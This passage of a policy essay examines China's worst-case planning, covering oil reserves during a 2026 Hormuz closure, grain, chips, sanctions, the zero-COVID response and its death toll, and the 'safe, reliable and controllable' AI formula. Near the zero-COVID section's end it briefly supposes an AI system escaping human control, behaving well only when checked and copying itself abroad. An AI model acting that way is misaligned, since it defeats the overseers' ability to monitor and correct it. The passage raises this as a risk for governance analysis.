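Meng draws on an older model, the Third Front, which Mao began in 1964. Fearing an attack by the United States or the Soviet Union, China built factories in remote inland mountains. The programme took about two-fifths of the state's investment in construction between 1965 and 1980. Meng says that China launched it regardless of the cost, and credits it with preventing war. But China kept much of the programme secret, and factories that the enemy didn't know about could do little to deter an attack. Many of the factories were so hard to reach that they later closed or moved.

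### Oil: a reserve put to use

Oil is the best test of these preparations because part of what the planners feared has happened. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most of the Gulf's oil, largely closed.

China doesn't publish figures on its oil stocks, so the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates them from trade and refinery data. According to the EIA's *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026), China added an average of 1.1 million barrels a day to its stocks in 2025 and held nearly 1.4 billion barrels that December. At about $70 a barrel, a year's additions at that rate cost around $28 billion. China can sell the oil later, so the lasting cost is mainly storage and interest.

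The government held only about 360 million of those barrels. The EIA also counts the other billion, held in commercial tanks, because Beijing has reportedly told state oil companies since 2024 to keep emergency oil there. The companies also planned at least 169 million barrels of new storage for 2025 and 2026, according to Expansión's *La guerra en Medio Oriente amenaza el suministro de petróleo de China* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article estimated that China had 110 days of cover, compared with the 90 that rich countries aim for.

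China's advantage is smaller than the total suggests. One economist cited in Semafor's *China stockpiled three times as much crude as the US in 2025* (2026) argued that American and Japanese stocks would last longer, because China uses so much more energy.

When the shock came, China's seaborne crude imports fell from 11.5 million barrels a day in February to 6 million in June, according to International Energy Agency figures in EconoTimes' *China’s Seaborne Crude Imports Fell About 5.5 Million Barrels a Day* (2026). Russell (2026), in *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again*, estimates that about 940,000 barrels a day came out of storage in June, based on the gap between what refineries processed and what was available from imports and Chinese wells.

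That covered only about a sixth of the lost imports. China also needed less oil because it had stopped adding to storage. If it was still adding 1.1 million barrels a day in February, the two changes made up a little over a third of the loss. China made up much of the rest by refining less crude and exporting less fuel. Beijing told refiners to put domestic supply first, and in April fuel exports fell to their lowest level since January 2017, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc nối lại hoạt động tích trữ dầu thô* (2026), a Vietnamese report on Reuters calculations.

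By this method, China used about 73 million barrels from May to September, net of what it added in July, or only 5% of the stock it held in December. Sputnik's *媒体：中国炼油厂10月将更多地使用进口原料* (2026) cites a higher estimate from the data firm Vortexa, that China had used 147 million barrels since the war began and had 1.09 billion left. On either estimate, China kept most of its reserve, and it started adding oil again in October.

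A reserve this large could help in a much worse emergency. At February's rate of imports, 1.4 billion barrels would replace all seaborne deliveries for about four months. The stock would make sense as preparation for a naval blockade, though we can't tell from its size whether planners had one in mind.

China had also left itself exposed by relying on Iranian oil. In 2025 it bought about 1.4 million barrels a day from Iran, roughly 12% of its crude imports, because sanctions made the oil cheap. Planners who thought only about the worst case would have been more careful about depending on Iran.

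### Grain, factories, chips and money

Food is an older worry. China's finance ministry budgeted 131.66 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in 2025 for stocks of grain, cooking oil and other supplies. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks and an even larger share of its maize stocks. But China imports more than 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, mostly for cooking oil and animal feed, so in a long blockade people would probably have bread and rice but much less pork.

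In July 2024 the Third Plenum called for a "strategic hinterland" and back-up capacity for key industries, a modern successor to the Third Front. The Central Committee repeated the call in October 2025 in its proposals for the next five-year plan. Neither document lists the factories or gives a budget, so it is hard to judge how much China is giving up for these plans.

The sums are clearer for chips. A national investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Xi again called for better Chinese AI chips at the Politburo's April 2025 study session (CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). China is still far from self-sufficient in chips. It imported about $385 billion worth in 2024, although many of them left the country again inside phones and computers.

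China has also prepared for financial sanctions. Its own system for international payments in yuan, opened in 2015, handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024. China's recorded holdings of US government bonds fell from about $1.3 trillion in 2013 to less than $700 billion in late 2025, though it may hold more through other countries. A June 2021 law allows the government to retaliate against people and organisations that help impose foreign sanctions. These measures would reduce the damage from sanctions like those imposed on Russia, but they would not fully protect a country with more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, much of it in Western currencies.

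### Judging the preparations by the five marks

These preparations clearly meet some of the five marks of tail-risk reasoning. China accepted costs, especially for oil that might have sat in tanks for decades. It also acted in time, filling the tanks before the war in Iran. By contrast, the leadership let the visible danger of shadow banking grow for years.

The government has revised its plans too. According to a Eurasia Group note reported in *توقعات بإعادة الصين ملء مخزونات النفط بمعدل 400 ألف برميل يومياً* (Al Eqtisadiah, a Saudi newspaper, 2026), Beijing has managed crude stocks centrally since April 2026. It now gives refiners three to five months to replace the oil they use, instead of one or two, so they don't have to buy when prices are highest. The change came during the crisis and is fairly small, but it is what one would expect if officials were learning from events.

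"Extreme circumstances" could mean a blockade, sanctions or a war over Taiwan, and the public texts don't specify which. The preparations are more specific. Oil reserves help if tankers can't arrive, and a separate payment system helps if foreign banks refuse to deal with China. Any detailed scenarios may well be secret, since publishing them would show an enemy where China is weak.

There is least evidence that officials report bad news to their superiors. In August 2021 the Party's discipline inspectors began a national drive against corruption in the grain trade, including managers who recorded purchases that never took place. In 2022 they investigated Zhang Wufeng, the former head of the national reserves agency. The leadership eventually learned that some of its records were false, but it needed an anti-corruption campaign to find out, and grain that was recorded but never bought would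 not be available in an emergency.

### Would China have done this anyway?

China arguably had ordinary reasons for much of this. Axios' *China stockpiled huge amounts of oil before Iran war* (2026) reports three causes of the 2025 stockpiling, drawn from a paper by the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. One was that oil was relatively cheap, which has little to do with security. The two more closely related to security were sanctions that threatened several of China's suppliers and a new energy law that required companies to hold larger reserves.

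China has an even stronger commercial motive for making electric cars and solar panels. It controls more than 70% of the world's supply chains for solar, wind, batteries and electric vehicles, Axios notes, and the war increased demand for these products. Chinese analysts cited in CNA's *China largely relies on its oil stockpiles amid global supply crunch* (2026) estimate that the country imports only 15% of its energy. This makes a blockade less dangerous, but China would have wanted these industries even if it expected permanent peace. The chip fund also predates the commission's call for extreme-scenario thinking by nine years.

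Still, cheap oil can't be the whole explanation. The United States could also have bought oil in 2025, but in December its strategic reserve held 413 million barrels, well below its capacity of 714 million, because American officials were waiting for lower prices. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States produces far more oil than China and has less need for a reserve. But if profit were the only motive, Beijing would not have needed to order Chinese companies to store emergency oil.

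The Center for Strategic Translation's editors have doubts about the Party's talk of danger, but even they find the connection with security "less forced" in the case of self-reliance. This seems right, because foreign governments had already cut off Chinese companies from some technologies before officials had a phrase for the danger.

A precaution with other benefits can also be sensible. If a chip factory makes money in peacetime, protection against sanctions costs less. But such a factory is weak evidence of tail-risk reasoning, because investors might have built it anyway. Spare factories far inland and oil kept in storage when prices are high are better evidence, since they bring little benefit unless something goes badly wrong. They show that the same leadership can use worst-case language and spend heavily to prepare for an event that may never happen, though they can't show that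 Xi's language caused the spending.

### An enemy abroad

Most of these economic preparations are for possible threats from a foreign adversary, which are much easier for officials to discuss because they can warn of an American blockade without accusing any Chinese official of a mistake. But anyone who warns that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of its own AI system is criticizing the laboratory, and perhaps the ministry that supervises it.

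The remedies also differ. Preparing for sanctions mostly means producing and storing more, which pleases local governments and state companies, while preventing an AI accident might mean delaying a product or not building a system. A large reserve may persuade an adversary that sanctions would fail, but it does not make an AI system safer. The chip programme might add to the danger, since it gives Chinese laboratories the means to train more powerful models after the United States has cut off their supply of chips.

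## Zero-COVID as a test of the doctrine

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-documented case of officials applying Xi's doctrine to a new hazard. An epidemic, unlike a foreign blockade, can start at home, so the first person to warn of one may embarrass a Chinese hospital, city government or ministry. Officials applied the doctrine for almost three years, with very different results at the beginning, middle and end.

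### The warning

After officials hid the spread of SARS for months in 2002 and 2003, the Chinese government set up an online network through which hospitals could report infectious diseases directly to Beijing. Doctors also had a special procedure for reporting pneumonia they could not explain. Both were supposed to stop local politicians from withholding bad news.

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began to see unexplained pneumonia, but hospitals deferred to local health officials instead of promptly entering the cases in the disease-reporting network. According to an official timeline by Xinhua (2020), the government reacted quickly, with the city's health commission sending hospitals an urgent notice on 30 December. The next day the city commission announced 27 cases and advised people to avoid crowded indoor places, and the National Health Commission sent a team to Wuhan.

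The authorities in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who raised the alarm. On 30 December Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, passed on a laboratory report that mentioned a SARS coronavirus. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, then warned his former classmates in a chat group. The hospital reprimanded Ai. On 3 January the police made Li sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. State media told the country that Wuhan police had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Li caught the virus and died on 7 February. In March, after a national investigation, the police withdrew his reprimand and apologised.

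For nearly two weeks in early January, local officials in Wuhan registered no new cases. The city and provincial legislatures were holding their annual meetings at the time, and officials did not want to disrupt them. Wuhan's mayor later told state television that a local government could release such information only after receiving authorization.

In a speech on 23 February 2020, Xi said he had made demands about the outbreak at a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on 7 January, though the readout published at the time did not mention the virus. The next step he listed was his instruction of 20 January. That evening, the respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people. On early estimates, infections were doubling about once a week, so they could have more than tripled between 7 and 20 January.

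Xi called the leadership's judgement accurate and its measures timely, and he blamed "serious problems" in Hubei and Wuhan, where the Party replaced the leaders. But he didn't say what he had demanded on 7 January, so we can't tell whether officials failed to carry out clear orders for almost two weeks or his orders were vague because the leadership had also underestimated the danger.

This first stage meets only one of the five marks of tail-risk reasoning. Xi had named the scenario, a SARS-like epidemic, in January 2018. Yet two years later, on 3 February 2020, he told the Standing Committee that stocks of protective clothing and similar supplies were seriously inadequate, according to the 2020 volume of his statements. The person best placed to report bad news had spent part of the previous month in a police station. In June, Xi described the weaknesses of the disease-control system as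 "old problems".

### The Wuhan lockdown

On 22 January the leadership ordered Hubei to stop people from leaving, a decision that Xi said had required "enormous political courage". Wuhan, a city of 11 million, closed its transport links the next morning and did not reopen them until 8 April. By late February, other provinces and the army had sent more than 330 medical teams with over 41,600 staff. China's economy shrank by 6.8% in the first quarter, its first contraction since quarterly records began in 1992.

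This came too late for Wuhan but in time for most of the country. By 23 February, 1,396 of China's counties and districts, or 46%, had no confirmed cases. Xi told low-risk areas to return to normal life and watch for infections from outside. He criticised local officials who had gone too far in blocking roads and warned against treating every place alike. The government came closer to real tail-risk reasoning here than at any other point in the pandemic, because it accepted enormous disruption, adjusted its measures to the evidence and, outside Hubei, acted before the harm had spread.

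By early December 2022, mainland China had officially reported about 5,200 COVID deaths, or fewer than 4 per million people. The United States had reported more than a million, or over 3,000 per million. China's count was incomplete, and Wuhan raised its total by half in April 2020, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

China's response compares less well with Taiwan's. Taiwanese officials began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and Taiwan recorded seven deaths in 2020 without a general lockdown. Taiwan is an island and had far fewer infections to trace, so its methods might not have worked in Hubei. Still, by acting on an early warning, it seems to have achieved much of what Wuhan needed 76 days of confinement to achieve.

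### What Xi meant by the phrase in 2020

Xi used "bottom-line thinking" several times that year, for different purposes. In February he listed it under caution, one of four qualities he wanted in officials, and said they should apply it to "risk factors" and not relax until the final victory. In April his concern was the damage the pandemic would do abroad. *Xi: Prepare for effects of world's woes* (Mo, 2020) reports him saying that China should prepare for a long period of external change and keep worst-case scenarios in mind. China Daily's bilingual summary of the same meeting includes the instruction about external change but omits "bottom-line thinking".

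Xi gave his most useful version of the doctrine on 2 June, at a meeting with medical experts. He told them to strengthen bottom-line thinking and called better early warning the most urgent task in public health. Of the four steps in the official slogan (early detection, reporting, isolation and treatment), he said detection was the key. Wuhan had shown the need for early detection, though reporting had gone wrong there too.

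On 22 May, by contrast, Xi said that China could protect people's lives and health "at any cost" (不惜一切代价). He had just been talking about patients, whose treatment the state was paying for. The principle is honourable in a hospital, but as a general rule for fighting a virus it conflicts with his 2016 warning about absolute security. After 2020, officials followed the May statement far more closely than the 2016 warning.

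### Omicron and Shanghai

Vaccines should have changed the calculation, because they greatly reduced the harm of living with the virus. By September 2021, a billion people in China were fully vaccinated. But the government relied on Chinese inactivated-virus vaccines and did not authorize foreign mRNA vaccines for its citizens on the mainland. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that, before the Omicron variant, two doses of one of the main Chinese vaccines cut deaths among people aged 80 and over by 55%.

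The bigger problem was low vaccination among the oldest people. Most rich countries vaccinated them first, while China had started with working-age adults. In March 2022 only about half of those aged 80 and over had received two doses, and fewer than one in five had a booster. Some families and doctors feared side effects in frail patients, and waiting seemed safe as long as there was almost no virus around.

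Omicron made waiting dangerous. It spread so easily that stopping every outbreak became almost impossible, as *Feasible intervention combinations for achieving a safe exit of the Zero-COVID policy* (2023) explains, though it was less likely to make vaccinated people seriously ill. It was deadly in Hong Kong, where many old people had no protection. Omicron had killed 9,382 people there by 3 June 2022, compared with 590 in the whole of mainland China, according to *A Deep Learning-Enhanced Compartmental Model and Its Application in Modeling Omicron*. That was nearly 1,300 deaths per million people in Hong Kong and fewer than one per million on the mainland.

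A Chinese official could conclude from Hong Kong that the mainland must never let the virus in, and also that it had to vaccinate its old people at once in case the virus got in anyway. A planner preparing for the worst would have drawn both conclusions, but the leadership put most of its effort into keeping the virus out.

On 28 March 2022, Shanghai began a lockdown that officials had planned to last about four days in each half of the city. Many of its 25 million residents were still confined at the end of May. People ran short of food, and some could not get medical care. The city's economy shrank 13.7% in the second quarter from a year earlier, and China's economy grew 3% in 2022, against a target of about 5.5%. In mid-April, only 62% of Shanghai's residents aged 60 and over were fully vaccinated.

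Officials who let an outbreak spread risked dismissal, so many went further than Beijing asked, as they usually do in a campaign. In Xi'an in January 2022, a hospital kept a heavily pregnant woman waiting outside over her COVID test, and she lost the baby. In September, a bus taking people to quarantine in Guizhou crashed at night, killing 27. By official figures, the virus had killed two people in that province. In June, the National Health Commission had listed nine things that local governments must not do, such as restricting travel from low-risk areas, but superiors still judged local officials on infections.

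By then, Xi had tied the policy to political loyalty. On 5 May the Standing Committee told officials to struggle against anyone who distorted, doubted or rejected it. Five days later the head of the World Health Organization said the strategy was unsustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. In June Xi said some temporary damage to the economy was better than harm to people's lives, and that giving up the policy would have had unthinkable consequences.

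Xi was right about the danger. By the five marks, the government had named a scenario and was clearly willing to pay to prevent it. But it had made contrary evidence hard to report, and it changed its plans too slowly when the virus changed. Guangdong province alone spent 71 billion yuan on pandemic control in 2022, while tens of millions of old people across China still lacked the vaccinations that would protect them if control failed.

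### A forecast seven months early

The leadership could have read a forecast of an unprepared exit from zero-COVID. *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (Cai, Deng et al., 2022) appeared in Nature Medicine on 10 May 2022. Several of the researchers worked at Fudan University in Shanghai, which was then under lockdown.

Researchers simulated what would happen if 20 infected people entered China and the government imposed no strict controls. Their model divided the population by age and vaccination status, and they based its rate of spread on the first week of the Shanghai outbreak. It projected 1.55 million deaths over six months. At the peak, a million patients would need intensive care, nearly 16 times the number of intensive care beds. About three-quarters of the dead would be unvaccinated people aged 60 and over.

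The model also estimated how much preparation could reduce deaths. About 52 million people over 60 had not completed their vaccinations. Vaccinating everyone eligible in that age group would reduce deaths by 61%, or roughly 940,000. Giving a highly effective antiviral drug to every patient with symptoms would reduce them by 89%, though no country had that many pills. No single measure would bring deaths down to the level of a normal flu season, about 88,000, but a combination could.

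China may have had time to give 52 million people two doses each. Cai and colleagues assumed that it could give 5 million booster doses a day. At that rate, the doses would take about three weeks of the country's vaccination capacity, plus the wait between doses. Persuading reluctant families would have been much harder than supplying the vaccine, but the government had nearly seven months to try, and it was able to test whole cities in a day.

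### The exit

On 11 November 2022 the government shortened quarantine and again told local officials not to add their own restrictions. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Parts of the city had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many Chinese people believed barriers had slowed the rescue, but officials denied this. Over the following days protesters gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, some holding blank sheets of paper, and a few in Shanghai called for Xi to resign.

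On 7 December the government dropped most of the remaining controls. The protests probably sped this up, but the easing had begun before the fire, local governments were running out of money, and Omicron was already spreading in many cities. The leadership may have abandoned zero-COVID because it could no longer sustain it.

Only eight days earlier, on 29 November, officials had announced a new drive to vaccinate people aged 80 and over. About two-thirds of this group had completed their first course by then, and 40% had received a booster. Pharmacies soon ran out of ordinary fever medicine. Winter was the worst season to ease controls, and the Lunar New Year holiday, when hundreds of millions of people travel, was approaching.

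*Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from ‘zero-COVID’* (2023) estimates that infections doubled every 1.6 days in early and mid-December 2022. At that speed, a thousand cases become a million in 16 days. It also estimates that 97% of the population caught the virus in December. That may be too high, but surveillance by China's disease-control centre also suggested that about nine in ten people had been infected by 19 January. The researchers argue that the government should have relaxed its controls gradually, so that patients did not all reach hospitals in the same few weeks.

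Planning for the worst mattered most at this stage, because deaths are irreversible and the measures most likely to prevent them had to come before the wave. The government failed on nearly every criterion. Its own scientists had given it a detailed scenario, but it had no adequate plan to deal with it.

### How many people died

China's disease-control centre reported about 81,000 COVID deaths in hospitals between 9 December and 30 January. This figure leaves out everyone who died at home. Researchers abroad therefore tried to estimate "excess" deaths, the number above what would be normal for the period.

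In *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) first used obituaries from three universities, two in Beijing and one in Harbin, that publish a notice whenever a current or retired employee dies. At the Beijing universities, deaths in December were five times the expected number. The researchers then measured how often people in each province searched for words such as "crematorium" and "funeral parlour" on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. They assumed that the relation between searches and deaths was the same everywhere. For example, if searches doubled in Beijing while deaths tripled, a province where searches rose by half would have twice the usual deaths.

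The study estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over, with a range from 0.71 million to 4.43 million. Its method is ingenious but fragile, because university staff are older and better off than most people and the Harbin figures are based on 31 deaths in two months.

*Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead used a model of how the virus spread. *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) used only Baidu searches. Fung and colleagues reviewed this research and found two more national estimates, one by Jha and colleagues from a survey about deaths in people's families, and one by Raphson and Lipsitch that covered only city dwellers.

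| Source | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Forecast of a wave starting in March 2022 | 1.55 million |
| Du and colleagues | Model of the actual wave | 1.41 million (1.14–1.73 million) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Obituaries and web searches, ages 30 and over | 1.87 million (0.71–4.43 million) |
| Jha and colleagues | Family survey | 1.35 million |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | Indirect data, city dwellers only | 0.92 million (0.43–1.45 million) |
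| *Inferring China’s excess mortality* | Web searches | 0.71 million |
| China's disease-control centre | COVID deaths in hospitals | About 81,000 |

The first two figures and the last are for deaths from COVID, and the others are for all deaths above normal. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of "normal". Xiao's team expected 1.3 million deaths in two months, while the lowest estimate is based on an expected 2.2 million in three. A calculation by Liu, described in *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China*, used a worse baseline. It found more than four million excess deaths by the end of 2022 by comparing those years with the average for 2015 to 2019, which is too low because deaths rise every year in an ageing country.

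Fung and colleagues rated all the national studies as having a high risk of bias. They gave full marks only to two small Chinese studies that used official death registers in Shanghai. In one district, 20,990 people died between 7 December and 23 February, 174% more than the roughly 7,650 the researchers had expected. Xiao's team, who had no access to the registers, had estimated a 176% increase for Shanghai as a whole. The match may be partly luck, since the periods and age groups differ, but it makes the higher estimates harder to dismiss.

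A death toll of one to two million seems most likely. Even the lowest excess-death estimate is almost nine times the official count. The May 2022 forecast was about right, but it was for a slower wave in a different season, so some of its errors probably cancelled out.

### Lives saved and dangers ignored

Defenders of Zero-COVID can accept all this and still argue that the policy saved more people than its ending killed. According to *Inferring China's excess mortality*, 1.48 million fewer people died between January 2020 and November 2022 than would have died in normal times. Subtracting the deaths in the exit wave leaves about 767,000 lives saved. The researchers admit that these figures are imprecise. The estimates rely on searches for funeral services, and families may have searched less often because the authorities restricted funerals, which would make the number of lives saved look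 too large.

But comparing the policy with normal times understates what it prevented, because 2020 would not have been normal without it either. At the death rate the United States reported up to December 2022, China would have lost about 4.5 million people. Most Chinese people were first exposed to the virus only after they had been vaccinated and when a milder variant was circulating. The policy's defenders have a much stronger case than its critics for 2020 and most of 2021, when the alternative was a deadlier virus spreading through a population without immunity.

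The worst-case argument does not justify zero-COVID in 2022. By then China had an alternative to zero infections or catastrophe, since it could have spent the year preparing for a slower and safer exit. Critics also point out that the policy protected people from one danger by exposing them to others. Nobody has a reliable national count of the people who died because a lockdown kept them from treatment, or of the small businesses that closed for good. Local officials reported infections every day, but the figures that decided their careers did not include these other harms.

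The two meanings of "bottom line" help explain what went wrong. In early 2020 the leadership prepared for the worst and adapted as it learned. By 2022 zero infections had become a line that nobody was allowed to cross, and this stopped officials from planning how to cross it safely, because anyone who proposed such a plan would have sounded as if he wanted to surrender. The ban also focused attention on one worst case, a mass outbreak, and drew it away from another that was becoming more likely every month, in which the controls failed while the oldest people were still unprotected.

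### Warning systems since the pandemic

The government has tried to correct the first failure. In May 2020 Xi asked for a system that would collect warnings from sources including hospital reports, individual medical workers, research findings and the monitoring of public opinion. But software that monitors public opinion can alert the police to a doctor's message about a strange pneumonia as easily as it can alert epidemiologists.

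A new national disease-control agency opened in 2021. In April 2025 the legislature revised the law on infectious diseases, which now rewards prompt reporting of outbreaks and protects people from legal liability if the alarm proves false. This is a sensible answer to what happened in Wuhan, but it covers reports to the authorities, not warnings to friends like the one Li Wenliang gave.

The reforms have had one modest test. In November 2023, when large numbers of children in northern China fell ill with pneumonia, the World Health Organization asked for data and received it within about a day. The causes were familiar germs, so officials had little to hide. The reforms do less to address the later failures, because no reporting network can make a leader abandon a policy he has staked his reputation on.

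### From a virus to an AI system

In a 2023 essay for Foreign Affairs, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that Beijing's record of mismanaging crises, including COVID-19, made a serious AI accident in China more worrying. The record is more mixed, since the same government contained the virus in 2020 when most others could not. But the weakness they identified is real, and it lay at the point where an AI accident would also begin.

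An engineer who wanted to report a dangerous model would be in much the same position as the doctors in Wuhan, with incomplete evidence and a local government that might be proud of the company. A rule protecting people who raise false alarms would be useful there too. It would also help to decide, before anyone's career depended on the answer, which results would lead the government to tighten or loosen its controls.

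Other lessons from zero-COVID do not transfer to AI. Laboratory tests can detect COVID, and officials could track case counts daily. There is no comparable test for whether an AI system is escaping human control, and a capable system might behave well whenever people were checking it. China also learned about Omicron from countries the variant reached first, whereas the first serious loss of control over AI could happen anywhere, including in a Chinese laboratory.

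Containment would also be different. The government lost most of January 2020 but could still protect the rest of the country by closing the roads and railways out of Wuhan. It could not do the same with software that had already copied itself to computers in several countries. However, companies choose to build powerful AI systems, so a government could act earlier than with a virus and stop a dangerous system before it exists, though it would have to overrule people who expect to profit from it.

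## Safe, reliable and controllable: the formula for AI

The leadership requires AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), a formula that has barely changed since 2017. This standard is much harder to measure than success during the pandemic, which officials could judge by counting infections.

The three words overlap but have different meanings. *Anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. Something is reliable (可靠) if it consistently works as expected, and controllable (可控) if someone can direct and stop it. A drill that often breaks down but always stops when the worker releases the switch is controllable but unreliable. A heater with a jammed dial may reliably hold a room at 30 degrees for years, but nobody can control it. A rifle can be reliable and controllable and still be dangerous.

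"Controllable" also does not specify who should be in control, which could be the user, the company, the state or people in general. Chinese officials have used the word in at least four ways.

### The wording since 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its national AI plan in July 2017. The plan warns that AI may change employment, invade privacy, and challenge laws and international norms. It then calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Its list of problems does not include humans losing control of AI. According to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, the leadership's long-term worries included unemployment and changes in social ethics.

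The State Council came closer to expressing a fear of machines later in the plan, where it called for China to study "robot alienation" (机器人异化) with other countries. Marxists use "alienation" to describe how the things people make come to have power over them. The plan doesn't explain what the term means when applied to robots.

Xi used the formula at the Politburo's first study session on AI, on 31 October 2018. He told officials to "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of Xinhua's readout. The adjectives, which had described AI's development in 2017, now described AI itself. This is slightly stricter, since a well-run industry can still make a bad product, though the drafters may only have wanted a shorter phrase. Xi's use of the formula mattered more than the change in wording, because officials could now trace it to him.

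The formula takes up part of one sentence near the end of the 2018 readout. Most of the text is about research, industry and public services. Just before the sentence with the formula, Xi lists the uses of AI he wants in government, including more AI in public security, which means policing.

Even then, the formula's wording was not completely fixed. In June 2019 a government-appointed expert committee on AI governance published eight principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). The announcement uses "safe, controllable and reliable", while the principles use "safe, reliable and controllable". One of the eight principles is just "safe and controllable" (安全可控). Chinese officials are supposed to repeat formulas exactly, so this was careless, and it suggests that nobody thought the order mattered much.

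Xi returned to the full formula in April 2025, then used the shorter one in July 2026. On 8 July he said science and technology should be "向上向善、安全可控、造福人民" (roughly, a force for good, safe and controllable, and of benefit to the people). Nine days later in Shanghai, he again wanted AI to be "secure and controllable" (Qi, 2026, *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance*).

Each item in Xi's 8 July list has four characters, as Chinese slogans often do, and the full formula would have broken the rhythm. The State Council had also used the short version in its 2017 plan. The omission of "reliable" therefore doesn't show that Xi had stopped caring about reliability.

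### The study session of April 2025

The Politburo's first session on AI was about the technology's "current status and trends". The second, on 25 April 2025, was about strengthening AI's development and regulation.

Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented development opportunities, but also unprecedented risks and challenges", according to CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for using AI and ethical standards, and to build a system for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. These measures were meant to make AI safe, reliable and controllable.

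Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Helen Toner was struck by how closely the readout matched the Party's earlier statements on AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgement yet of concerns about AI safety.

In 2025 Xi was still using the adjectives "safe, reliable and controllable", as he had in 2018, although AI had meanwhile gone from recognising faces to writing software. His description of the risks had changed, however. In 2018 he asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", but by 2025 he had dropped the word "potential" and wanted a system to deal with them. He also called AI's risks unprecedented, which Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou write the leadership had never done before.

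Wagner and Zhou also point out that Xi gave no concrete risk scenario, so the readout lacks the first of the five marks of tail-risk reasoning. They think the Politburo may have discussed the most advanced risks, because Chinese security experts increasingly write about them, but have no confirmation.

The readout gives far more detail about what China should build than about risk. The paragraph on risk has about 100 Chinese characters, while the three before it, on core technology, applications and policy support, total about 360. Xinhua's headline mentions self-reliance and applications but not safety. Officials could learn from the text that the leadership wanted high-end chips, basic software and computing centres, and that they could support AI through taxes and government purchasing, but not which AI systems to monitor or what should set off a warning.

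Xi also admitted that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. CSIS includes this sentence, but CSET's translation doesn't. The admission helps explain the emphasis on chips, which Paul Triolo sees as a direct response to American controls. He thinks China's leaders probably regard falling behind in AI as an existential threat. If he is right, the worst case the Politburo had in mind in April 2025 was that China would have too little AI.

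### A system borrowed from disaster work

Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are the ordinary steps of disaster management. On a river, gauges measure the water level. When it passes a set height, officials warn people downstream to carry out plans they have already made, such as evacuating a village. China's Emergency Response Law of 2007, which covers natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public safety, has one chapter on monitoring and early warning and another on response and rescue.

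The State Council's 2017 AI plan calls for an intelligent platform to monitor earthquakes, floods and other natural disasters, give early warning and coordinate the response. A separate section calls for an early-warning mechanism for the security of AI itself. By 2025 Xi was applying all three steps to the risks from AI.

Bottom-line thinking had also reached AI policy by then. In September 2021 the expert committee behind the 2019 principles issued a set of ethical norms for AI. Under the norms, managers should strengthen their bottom-line thinking and awareness of risk, monitor and assess risks, set up a warning mechanism and become better at handling ethical problems. This is the clearest link between Xi's general doctrine and AI, because his January 2019 speech on bottom-line thinking mentioned AI mainly as a subject for new laws.

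The norms are weak evidence that anyone acted on the doctrine. They contain no means of enforcement and no punishments, as the introduction to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out. But they show that the system Xi called for in 2025 was not a sudden reaction to chatbots. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the norms and in the February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan.

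It makes sense to borrow from disaster work because Chinese officials already know the procedure, and a warning is more useful if someone has decided in advance how to respond. A river gauge measures the water that causes a flood, but for AI, officials would first have to choose what to measure, such as reported accidents, a model's ability to hack into computers or how often it disobeys instructions. Flood water may also take days to travel down the Yangtze, which gives people time to move, while nobody knows how much warning there would be before a serious AI accident.

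### Four kinds of control

Rebecca Arcesati observes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech that "control" in Chinese AI policy may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The word can also mean control over what an AI system does by itself.

Political control concerns what AI tells people and what they do with it. The State Council's 2017 plan treats AI as a means of political control that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. But AI can also weaken the Party's hold on public opinion. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* reports that draft rules on ethics reviews, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), single out systems that can influence public opinion or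 "channel social consciousness".

In cybersecurity, a system is controllable if outsiders cannot take it over. A hacker who steals an administrator's password or tampers with a model's training data takes some control away from the system's owner. In 2019 Xi told officials working on cybersecurity to give equal weight to 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") and open innovation. The instruction appears in a Sichuan University collection of his statements.

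Cybersecurity can easily become an argument for buying Chinese products. Foreign business groups complained in 2015 that new rules requiring banks to use "secure and controllable" technology would shut them out, and Chinese authorities suspended the rules that April.

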